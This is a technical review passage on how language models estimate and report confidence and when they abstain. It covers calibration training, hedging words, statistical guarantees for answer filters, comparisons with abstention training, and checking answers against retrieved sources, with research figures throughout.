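Wang and colleagues examined three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Before any calibration training, all three stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence in wrong answers also clustered at a few high values. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell during training but its AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly switched among a few confidence values it used often. In testing, however, its average AUROC across eight sets of maths problems rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after.

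To address this, they fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They then pick equal numbers of examples for every target value so that the training covers the whole range. To avoid teaching bad reasoning, they train on the confidence statement of every answer but on the reasoning of right answers only. With this fine-tuning, RLCR's calibration error on the maths sets fell from 0.14 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On eight sets of general questions, the error fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71.

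Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, replace written numbers with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The model's reported confidence is the high-confidence token's share of the two tokens' combined probability. Because the model computes this number instead of sampling it, the developer can train it directly on the squared error, as Che and colleagues did. In Fan, Gao and colleagues' comparison on maths and programming tasks, this gave better accuracy and calibration than methods that train a written number.

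### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5. The Brier score, where lower is better, distinguishes this model from a more useful one. The constant reports score 0.24. If the model can instead divide its answers into two equal groups, one right 90% of the time and the other 30%, and reports 0.9 and 0.3, it is just as well calibrated but scores 0.15.

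Training can nevertheless improve calibration while making a model worse at sorting right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning stage, before any reinforcement learning, cut the calibration error on general questions from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. A score can also rank answers relatively well but be poorly calibrated. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the average probability of the answer's tokens had the highest AUROC of any method, 0.72, but a calibration error of 0.36. For abstention, poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With some answers marked right or wrong, a developer can rescale the scores or move the cut-off, but rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order can't improve the ranking.

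Good average calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. A model might state 80% confidence on every question, and be right on 95 of 100 questions about capital cities and 65 of 100 about drug doses. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the threshold for answering is 0.75, so the model answers every question. Its answers about capitals score 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 on average, while its answers about doses score −0.4.

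Damani and colleagues' ordinarily trained model stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset. It seemed well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it happened to be right about 90% of the time there. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a Gemma model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.08 on one set of maths problems, 0.30 on a harder set and 0.38 on real search queries. A developer who reported only the average of the three would understate the error on search queries.

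### Hedging in words

Chatbots usually answer in words rather than probabilities, and by default they hedge little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work in which models favoured decisive answers over expressions of uncertainty.

A developer can calibrate a hedge such as "probably" by collecting the model's answers that contain it and using an outside check to count how many are right. If 140 of 200 are right, "probably" stands for 70% in that model's output. The developer can then train the model to use the word only when the model's success rate is near 70%, or choose the word that readers already associate with a given rate. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its vocabulary from a meta-analysis of how people understand 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". However, it estimates the model's confidence from agreement among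 sampled answers, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to label its confidence low, medium or high, but these labels were less informative than numerical probabilities. Even with the extra fine-tuning, the labels had a calibration error of 0.16 on maths, compared with 0.09 for probabilities to two decimal places, and an AUROC of 0.80 instead of 0.86.

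Readers also misinterpret expressions of uncertainty. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people have taken "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. They also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. Patients may therefore infer different probabilities when a doctor says a rash is "possible" and when a doctor says a tumour is "possible", even if the doctor means the same probability by both.

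Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of likelihood. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with about 37% in the human studies. This mismatch is a problem for methods that use models to judge how confident a phrase sounds. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), for instance, rewrites answers with hedges that fit a target confidence, and uses a group of language models to determine what each hedge means.

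If a model used "I think" consistently, even in its own way, a developer could translate the phrase into a success rate. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they measured how often a model's other sampled answers agreed with the sentence containing it. This level of agreement was fairly stable within a dataset. For GPT-5, using a hedge's typical level to predict agreement for new uses gave an average error of 0.11 within the same dataset, but 0.26 on a different one. Different hedges also had similar levels of agreement. Much of the apparent order in their rankings came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the unhedged sentences were excluded, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different datasets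 fell from 0.86 to 0.39. The study measured agreement, not correctness, but it suggests that a success rate matched to "I think" on trivia questions may not hold for medical ones.

### Long answers with many claims

A single confidence number is a poor summary of a biography that makes ten claims. If each claim independently has a 0.95 chance of being true, there is a 0.60 chance that all ten are true, but a reader given only the 0.60 can't tell which claim to check. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* has the model state a confidence for each claim, and trains either the product or the lowest of these numbers as the confidence in the whole response.

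In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) score each claim separately. The model lists its claims with a confidence for each, and an automatic checker compares the claims with retrieved evidence. Liu and Wang found that a single reward for true claims and good calibration led the model to state high confidence in everything, so they train the two separately. For calibration, they show the model pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidence, and train it to prefer the one whose confidence better matches the checker's results. They then reward true claims, leaving the confidence statements out of that update.

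On FactBench, a set of open-ended factual requests, AUROC rose from 0.54 for the untrained model to 0.67 for the trained one, and calibration error fell from 0.16 to 0.14. On biographies, training raised the share of true claims from 46% to 66%, but the model's confidence separated true claims from false ones no better than before (AUROC slipped from 0.69 to 0.68), and calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19.

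## Withholding answers with a threshold set outside the model

In selective answering, the model answers every question, a confidence estimator scores each answer, and a filter replaces any answer that scores below a cut-off with "I don't know". The estimator can use token probability, semantic entropy, a probe or the model's stated confidence. The developer sets the cut-off outside the model, using calibration questions, which have known answers and were not used to train the model or the estimator.

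The filter does not change the model, so the developer can move the cut-off at any time. The filter also works with uncalibrated scores, as long as they rank right answers above wrong ones.

### Risk at each level of coverage

Suppose a model answers 1,000 calibration questions and gets 220 of them wrong. Five possible cut-offs might give these results:

| Cut-off | Answers given | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
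|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 6 | 30% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 15 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 700 | 49 | 70% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 850 | 102 | 85% | 12% |
| none | 1,000 | 220 | 100% | 22% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible cut-off. Here it climbs from 2% on the left to 22% on the right, slowly at first and then steeply. If the estimator assigned scores at random, the curve would be roughly flat at 22%, because the filter would drop right and wrong answers at the same rate. With a perfect estimator, risk would stay at zero until coverage reached 78% and then rise. Researchers often compare estimators by the area under the curve, which is the average risk across all levels of coverage. A smaller area is better.

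Even a perfect estimator has to withhold some answers to reach a low risk. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If the model's error rate on all questions is *μ* and the target risk is *α*, the system must abstain on at least

(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of the questions. With an error rate of 22% and a target of 5%, that is 17.9%. Withholding 179 wrong answers and no right ones leaves 41 errors among 821 answers, which is 5%. None of the cut-offs in the table gets below 5% with a coverage above 50%, so most of the cost comes from imperfect ranking. For weak models on hard questions, the minimum itself is the problem. Kotte's five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were wrong on 80% of the questions in Natural Questions on average. With a target of 10%, any method would have to decline at least 78% of them.

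### From an observed error rate to a guarantee

At the cut-off of 0.8, the model got 15 of 500 answers wrong, an observed risk of 3%. The true risk on new questions could be higher, because the calibration questions may have been a lucky sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, limit it with an exact bound. For a cut-off that the developer fixed in advance, the 95% upper bound is the value of *b* that solves

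Σ C(500, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(500 − *j*) = 0.05, with *j* running from 0 to 15.

C(500, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* answers from 500, so the left-hand side is the probability of 15 or fewer errors if each answer is wrong with probability *b*. The solution is about 0.046. If the true risk were 4.6%, the developer would expect about 23 errors and would see 15 or fewer only 5% of the time. If the true risk were higher, 15 or fewer errors would be even less likely. The developer can therefore claim that the true risk is at most 4.6%, using a procedure that gives a false bound at most 5% of the time.

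Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. A simpler formula, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 500)) = 0.055 to the observed risk, which gives a much looser bound of 8.5%. More data tightens both bounds. With 150 errors among 5,000 answers, the observed risk is still 3%, but the Clopper–Pearson bound falls to 3.4%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on image classifiers rather than language models. They required 99.9% confidence and calibrated on about 25,000 images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. With a target risk of 5%, a ResNet-50 network classified 49% of new images and got 4.7% of those wrong. A target of 10% raised coverage to 65%, with a risk of 9.9%, and a target of 2% cut coverage to 26%. The risks were close to the targets because the calibration set was large.

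### The correction for trying many cut-offs

The 4.6% bound assumes that the developer chose the 0.8 cut-off before seeing the results. In practice, developers try many cut-offs and keep the most permissive one that passes, which favours cut-offs where the sample happened to contain few errors. If ten independent checks each had a 5% chance of giving a false bound, the chance of at least one false bound would be about 40%.

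The simplest correction divides the 5% chance of a wrong bound equally among the five cut-offs in the table, leaving 1% for each. The upper bound at 0.8 then rises from 4.6% to 5.3%, which misses the 5% error target. At 0.9, 6 errors among 300 answers give a bound of 4.8%, which meets it. The correction therefore reduces coverage from 50% to 30%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv divide the 5% among fewer checks by using a binary search. They start in the middle of the ranked answers and halve the remaining range at each step, moving to a more permissive cut-off if the bound is below the target and to a stricter one if it is not. With 1,000 calibration questions this takes ten steps, so each check gets a tenth of the 5% instead of a thousandth. The search can miss its target because risk does not always rise as the cut-off falls, but the bound for its final cut-off is still valid.

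Kotte avoids dividing the 5% by fixing the order of the checks. The procedure starts with the strictest cut-off, gives each check the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.9 passes with a bound of 3.9%, 0.8 passes with 4.6%, and 0.6 fails with 8.8%, so the developer uses 0.8 and keeps the coverage of 50%. The procedure can accept a cut-off whose true risk is too high only if the first such cut-off in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The strictest cut-off must still let enough answers through, because even with no errors it takes 59 answers to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%.

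Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) set the cut-off in *COIN* by the same stopping rule and tested the method on five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Over 100 random splits of two question sets, the average risk stayed below each target they tried. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of its right answers at a target risk of 15%, compared with 49% under an earlier method with a similar guarantee.

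Some earlier methods skip the correction. One accepts the most permissive cut-off at which the number of errors plus one is at most *α* times the number of answers given. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an exact counterexample in which this rule exceeds its target error rate. Lowering the cut-off adds answers, and each right one makes the condition easier to meet while each wrong one makes it harder, so a cut-off can pass by luck after stricter ones have failed.

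Their repair starts from a cut-off already shown to be safe on separate data and allows only a short search beyond it. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration questions, the target risk is 5%, and the safe cut-off lets through half of the questions at a true risk of 3%. By one of their formulas, the search can then go only seven answers further. The guarantee is sound, but the search adds little coverage when the risk at the safe cut-off is already close to the target.

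### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods get a guarantee from a different assumption, exchangeability, which means that the order of the questions carries no information. A new question is then as likely to be any one of the combined set as any of the calibration questions. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use this to choose a cut-off for a language model. With *n* calibration questions, they take the most permissive cut-off that satisfies

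(wrong answers given + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The added 1 counts the new question as an error in advance. Raising the cut-off never adds wrong answers, so the expected share of new questions answered wrongly is at most *α*. With 1,000 questions, the allowance is about 0.1 percentage points, whereas Hoeffding's formula would add about 3.9.

Unlike the bounds above, this guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. In the table, the cut-off of 0.6 meets a 5% target because (49 + 1)/1,001 is just under 5%, but 7% of the answers that users see are wrong. A user who receives an answer usually cares about the 7%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains why the conformal theorem doesn't extend directly to that figure. The theorem requires a loss that moves in one direction as the cut-off changes, and the error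 rate among given answers can move either way. The guarantee for the paper's proposed method becomes exact only as the calibration set grows.

The conformal guarantee also holds on average over calibration sets. A developer has only one, and an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that lets through too many errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also tested bounds that hold for at least 95% of calibration sets. With plenty of data, the better of these bounds gave almost the same results as the conformal rule.

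For the score, they sampled ten further answers from Gemini Pro and asked the same model how many matched its main answer. Some answers are long in Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have been somewhere. With 3,200 calibration examples and a target of 10%, the system declined 12% of these questions using this score and 22% using the probability of the answer's tokens. With either score, it gave wrong answers to about 8% of all questions. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores did about equally well. Both guarantees hold however poor the score is, but a poorer score makes the system decline more questions.

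### What breaks the guarantee

These guarantees all apply to the average over questions like those in the calibration set, answered by the same model and marked in the same way. They do not limit the risk on a particular subject or the chance that a particular answer is wrong. This limitation will matter for whether the answer expresses knowledge.

A cut-off can fail when the questions change. Kotte chose cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another, for example from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, with a target risk of 10%. The risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and the system met it in the other two only by declining almost every question. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new questions, so any cut-off that met the target would have had to withhold many answers. Adjusting the cut-off after each marked answer also missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers.

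A stricter monitor, which answers only while the accumulated evidence supports doing so, never exceeded the target. However, it also requires feedback on the withheld answers, so someone must find the correct answers to questions that the system declined. Kotte proves that feedback on the given answers alone cannot provide a guarantee that holds at every moment if the questions can change arbitrarily. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses such partial feedback and seeks a weaker guarantee. It bounds the algorithm's regret, meaning its accumulated loss compared with the best fixed choice, and converts this into a bound on the risk.

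The model can change as well. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and reduced the variance from 0.006 to 0.001. A cut-off of 0.9 set before this training would probably have let nearly every answer through afterwards. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), such training also makes models attempt far more questions, so the filter has more wrong answers to catch. A developer therefore needs to choose the cut-off again after every update. Doing so restores the guarantee but doesn't recover the information the scores lost. As Fan and colleagues note, a wrong answer stated with high confidence passes through a filter that relies on stated confidence.

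The effect of marking mistakes depends on whether they are random. When most of the accepted answers are right, random mistakes turn more right answers into apparent errors than the reverse, so the filter becomes too strict. *SCOPE* (2026) applies a filter to language models that judge which of two responses is better. With up to 20% of the calibration labels reversed at random, the true risk stayed below the 10% target, but when 20% were reversed, coverage fell almost to zero in many cases. *IntroConformal* (2026) found the same pattern in a model that describes images, where random mistakes raised abstention from 25% to 77%.

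Marking mistakes are more dangerous when they lean one way. If an automatic marker passes a third of the wrong answers because they sound plausible, the 15 recorded errors mean there are really 22 or 23, so about 4.5% of the accepted answers are wrong although the observed risk is still 3%. No bound computed from the faulty marks will reveal this. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues guard against it by checking a sample of the marks by hand. On Temporal Sequences, they found that marking by word overlap with the reference answer made 13 mistakes in 100 with one formula and 45 with another. They used a language model as the marker instead and set its threshold so that it made 4 mistakes in 100. They concluded that the true error rate should be at most 5 percentage points above the measured one, which is still a large allowance when the target is 5% or 10%.

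### Filters compared with abstention training

A developer who wants a model to abstain can filter its answers or train it to decline, by refusal tuning or reinforcement learning. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. Earlier scores did not allow this comparison because they mix the quality of the decisions with the number of abstentions. In the paper's example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but these figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the filter's cut-off so that the filtered model answers exactly as many questions as the trained one, then compare their risks.

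They then split the risk into parts. Let *r*₀ be the starting model's error rate on all questions and *c* the coverage. The risk is

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*_ans − *G*_dis × (1 − *c*)/*c*.

*G*_ans measures how much training improved the answers. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers that it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. *G*_dis measures how well the withheld questions were chosen, and is the share of them that the starting model got wrong. A filter changes no answers, so its *G*_ans is zero.

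The starting Qwen2.5-7B model was wrong on 66.9% of the questions in Natural Questions. TruthRL, the three-way reward described earlier, trained it to answer 50.6% of them. Dividing 66.9 by 0.506 gives 132.3, the starting point for calculating the split for both methods.

| Method | *r*₀/*c* | Better answering | Better withholding | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 132.3 | −6.5 | −85.3 | 40.5% |
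| Filter with semantic entropy | 132.3 | 0 | −86.0 | 46.3% |

The filter chose slightly better what to withhold, and TruthRL still had the lower risk because its training had improved the answers.

The same held across three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B) and three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). With semantic entropy as the estimator, an average of 84.6% of the answers the filter withheld were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. The two differed by at most 1.4 points in each of the nine pairings of model and question set. TruthRL's advantage in answering averaged 5.1 points.

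This holds only if the estimator is good. P(True) reached 74.8%, but the average probability of the answer's tokens reached only 59.5%. Withholding answers at random would have scored about 55%, the average error rate implied by the study's figures, so token probability was barely better than chance here. A developer who compared TruthRL only with the token-probability filter would wrongly conclude that abstention training teaches a model something no filter can match.

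### Training for accuracy before filtering

If abstention training helps by improving the model's answers, a developer could get the same benefit by training the model to answer well and leaving abstention to a filter. Zhang and colleagues tried this using reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then trained a probe on the new model's activations to score its answers. They compared the result with R-Tuning, with TruthRL at three different rewards for abstaining, and with UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the advantage of abstaining during training. Each row of the table gives the average risk over the nine pairings at the coverage of the model named in that row.

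| Abstention-trained model | Its risk | Probe filter on the starting model | Accuracy training, then probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The filter beat R-Tuning and UCPO without further training of the model. It beat TruthRL only after the accuracy training, when its risk was 1.5 points lower on average and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons.

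That average combines very different results across models. On Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three built to reason at length before answering, the combination won all nine comparisons and its risk was about 5 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two models it won 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, the overall advantage shrank to 0.2 points. The results are good evidence that a filter can match abstention training, but weaker evidence that it is generally better.

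The filter has a clearer advantage in control over coverage, because the developer can reach any coverage by moving the cut-off. TruthRL required a separate training run for each reward, and changing its reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine pairings. In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B, coverage was almost complete when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for an error. It dropped abruptly at −0.9, much like the changes Jha and colleagues found, and changed little at higher rewards.

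Adding a filter to a TruthRL model gives only part of this control, because the filter can't recover answers the model has declined to give. But at low coverage, this combination sometimes had a lower risk than accuracy training followed by a filter. Its risk was competitive on Natural Questions and PopQA and nearly identical on TriviaQA, so abstention training may still help when a developer wants only the answers least likely to be wrong.

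### What accuracy training does to the scores

Accuracy training raised every model's accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but often made its confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The decline was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy all got worse. The probe was less affected because Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the new model's activations and graded answers.

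Accuracy training usually improved answers enough to offset the worse scores, reducing the area under the risk-coverage curve in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and estimator. The exceptions can be severe when the filter lets through only a few answers, because the risk then depends mostly on whether the highest-scoring answers are right. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions at 15% coverage, accuracy training raised the filter's risk from 20% to 37% with semantic entropy but lowered it from 28% to 24% with the retrained probe.

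Marking errors probably do not explain the difference between the methods. The automatic marker agreed with people on 91% of 300 sampled outputs. It accepted one response that people had not marked right and rejected 25 that they had marked right. The reported risks are therefore probably somewhat too high, but the marker was about equally strict with the models trained for accuracy and those trained with TruthRL.

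The study tests only a narrow case of the choice between training and filtering. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. The questions have short factual answers, and the models answered them without retrieved documents. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each question set and tested it on new questions from the same set, so the results do not show how well either method works on unfamiliar subjects. They also matched coverage on the test questions themselves, which is a fair way to compare two rankings. However, a developer has to choose the cut-off beforehand, using the bounds and corrections described above, and would usually have to accept lower coverage to guarantee the same risk.

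## Checking answers against retrieved sources

Unlike a filter, a source check uses evidence about the particular claim the model has just made.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A typical check has four steps.

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own.
2. Search for documents about each claim.
3. Have a judging model, usually another language model, decide whether the documents support the claim, contradict it or are silent on it.
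4. Assert the supported claims, and revise, hedge or drop the others. If too little is left, abstain.

Suppose a model writes "Artemis II carries a crew and orbits the Moon." The system first splits this into "Artemis II carries a crew" and "Artemis II orbits the Moon", repeating the name so that the second claim makes sense alone. It then searches and finds an article that lists the astronauts, along with a planned route that loops around the Moon without entering orbit. The article supports the first claim and contradicts the second, so the system revises the answer to "Artemis II carries a crew and loops around the Moon." If the article had not described the route, the system could have searched again, hedged the second claim or left it out. If it had checked the sentence as a whole, it could only have kept or withheld both claims.

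Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found the error about the orbit in one of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. They also use a label for claims on which the sources disagree, such as whether Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2023 or 2024, and hedging suits these cases best.

When the retrieved sources neither support nor contradict a claim, whether the system should keep it depends on the penalty for errors. If human checkers find that 60% of such claims are true, the system should keep them when the penalty is 1 (a threshold of 0.5) and drop them when it is 3 (a threshold of 0.75).

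The first step, extracting claims, can also go wrong. Xu and colleagues' model extracted 1,379 claims from 100 summaries. Only 24 were faulty, but the model missed another 273 facts, about 17% of the total. In a system that checks answers before showing them, a missed fact would reach the user unchecked.

### Using the check as a training reward

A developer can make the same comparison during training and reward the model for passing it. The trained model may then answer users without any source check. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models this way in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They saved up to ten web pages for each training request, and a larger model judged each reply against the most relevant passages. A reply earned a reward of 1 if the judge found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. The judge read the whole reply at once, which was two to four times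 faster than checking each claim.

The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, calculated from the paper's figures. PopQA contains short factual questions, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA | After training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
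| GPQA | Before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA | After training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, training cut wrong answers by 44.4 points and right answers by only 2.4. This is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.05 of the credit for a right one. On GPQA, the penalty must be above about 0.2. When Chen and colleagues required the trained model to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost knowledge. But when it was allowed to abstain, about 60% of the answers it gave on PopQA were still wrong.

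Training also made longer replies more selective. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. A judging model with retrieved documents also produced these counts, so they are less independent of the training method than the results on short questions.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. Answering gets *p* on average, so a model trained only to maximise this reward would abstain unless it was certain. The models kept answering because a KL penalty held them close to their original behaviour. In one comparison, the model gave short, uninformative replies when the penalty's coefficient was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

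The reward also gives full marks to an invented detail that no saved page mentions. Rewarding the share of claims that the pages support would close this gap, but it led the model towards vague, safe statements. With this reward, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 with the binary reward.

### Why support is not truth

A retrieved document can support an answer that is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages that answered a question, after replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. The models were supposed to abstain, but as the title indicates, prompting them to do so failed. Checking the wrong answer against the altered passage can't reveal the error, because the two match. Detecting it takes other information, such as a second source or the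 model's memory, so two of the five methods in the study had the model answer again without the passage.

A source can also be out of date or about the wrong place. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the chatbots gave many reliable answers but sometimes presented outdated information as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An old government page, or a page about England, could fully support such an answer.

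A true claim can also fail the check. Only 48% of the claims in Xu and colleagues' climate category counted as supported, mainly because Google's summaries gave live weather figures and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. The researchers also did not save pages from social media and video sites. Across all topics, they found no consistent support for 11.0% of claims. That figure would fall to about 5.3% if the unsaved pages supported every failed claim they might have covered.

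### How often judging models are wrong

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, measured a judge's errors and corrected for them. They used HallOumi, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, to decide whether the pages cited in Google's health summaries supported the statements that cited them. People then checked 100 of its verdicts. The paper's figures imply these counts:

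| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 51 | 16 |
| People: not supported | 3 | 30 |

HallOumi's verdicts matched human judgments 81% of the time. People agreed with 51 of its 54 "supported" verdicts (94%) but only 30 of its 46 "unsupported" verdicts (65%).

These counts make it possible to correct the overall result. HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (76.1%), and 3 of the 33 that they did not (9.1%). If *s* is the true share of supported statements, the share it accepts should be

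0.761*s* + 0.091(1 − *s*).

In the full study it accepted 47.1%. Solving for *s* gives (0.471 − 0.091)/(0.761 − 0.091) = 0.567, the paper's corrected estimate of 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, because there were only 100 human checks.

An overly strict judge causes over-refusal, especially for long answers. If HallOumi's errors were independent, an answer with ten supported statements would have only a 0.761¹⁰ = 6.5% chance of having all ten accepted. A system that withheld any answer containing a rejected statement would withhold nearly all such answers. Removing only the rejected statements would lose about a quarter of the supported ones.

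Xu and colleagues' judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, did better. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts, and the estimated agreement rate was 95.6% after weighting for how common each label was. However, the sample had only 20 verdicts for each of five labels. The judge made one error on the most common label, which was for claims that a source directly supports and covered 85% of all claims. The true error rate for that label could be as high as 22% by the Clopper–Pearson bound.

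### What retrieved documents do to abstention

Many assistants retrieve documents before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the documents sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Judging sufficiency doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can do it for new questions. However, documents that give a wrong answer can also count as sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples.

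Models of that period abstained less when they had documents. The share of questions they declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, because documents let a model answer more questions correctly. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any documents at all made the models more confident.

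Models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the documents were insufficient, sometimes because they already knew the answer or because the documents supplied one missing fact. Abstaining on all such questions would therefore be too strict. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's stated confidence to predict errors, and withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of HotpotQA questions, this method raised the accuracy of its answers by more than 5 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. The sufficiency verdict brought no improvement over confidence alone for Gemma 27B on Musique, a harder set of questions that require combining several facts.

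Irrelevant documents can have the opposite effect and make a model decline questions it could have answered. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026). They took questions that Qwen2.5-7B could usually answer without documents and gave it ten passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. A model asked when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, for instance, might see a passage about a new bobsleigh event at those games and reply "I don't know." The table gives the share of the answerable questions that the model declined, before and after R-Tuning.

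| Documents | Original model | After R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.5% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 67.8% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 6.6% |

When given only irrelevant documents, the original model should have answered about half of the questions it refused. The paper's figures imply that it should have answered about half of all the questions, so its refusals were no more accurate than chance. R-Tuning doubled the number of refusals but made them hardly any more accurate. When given one relevant passage, the original model no longer refused questions it should have answered.

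These findings are compatible with those of Joren and colleagues, whose documents often contained all or part of the answer. In both studies, the documents changed how often the models tried to answer, but did not reliably help them distinguish the questions they could answer from those they couldn't.

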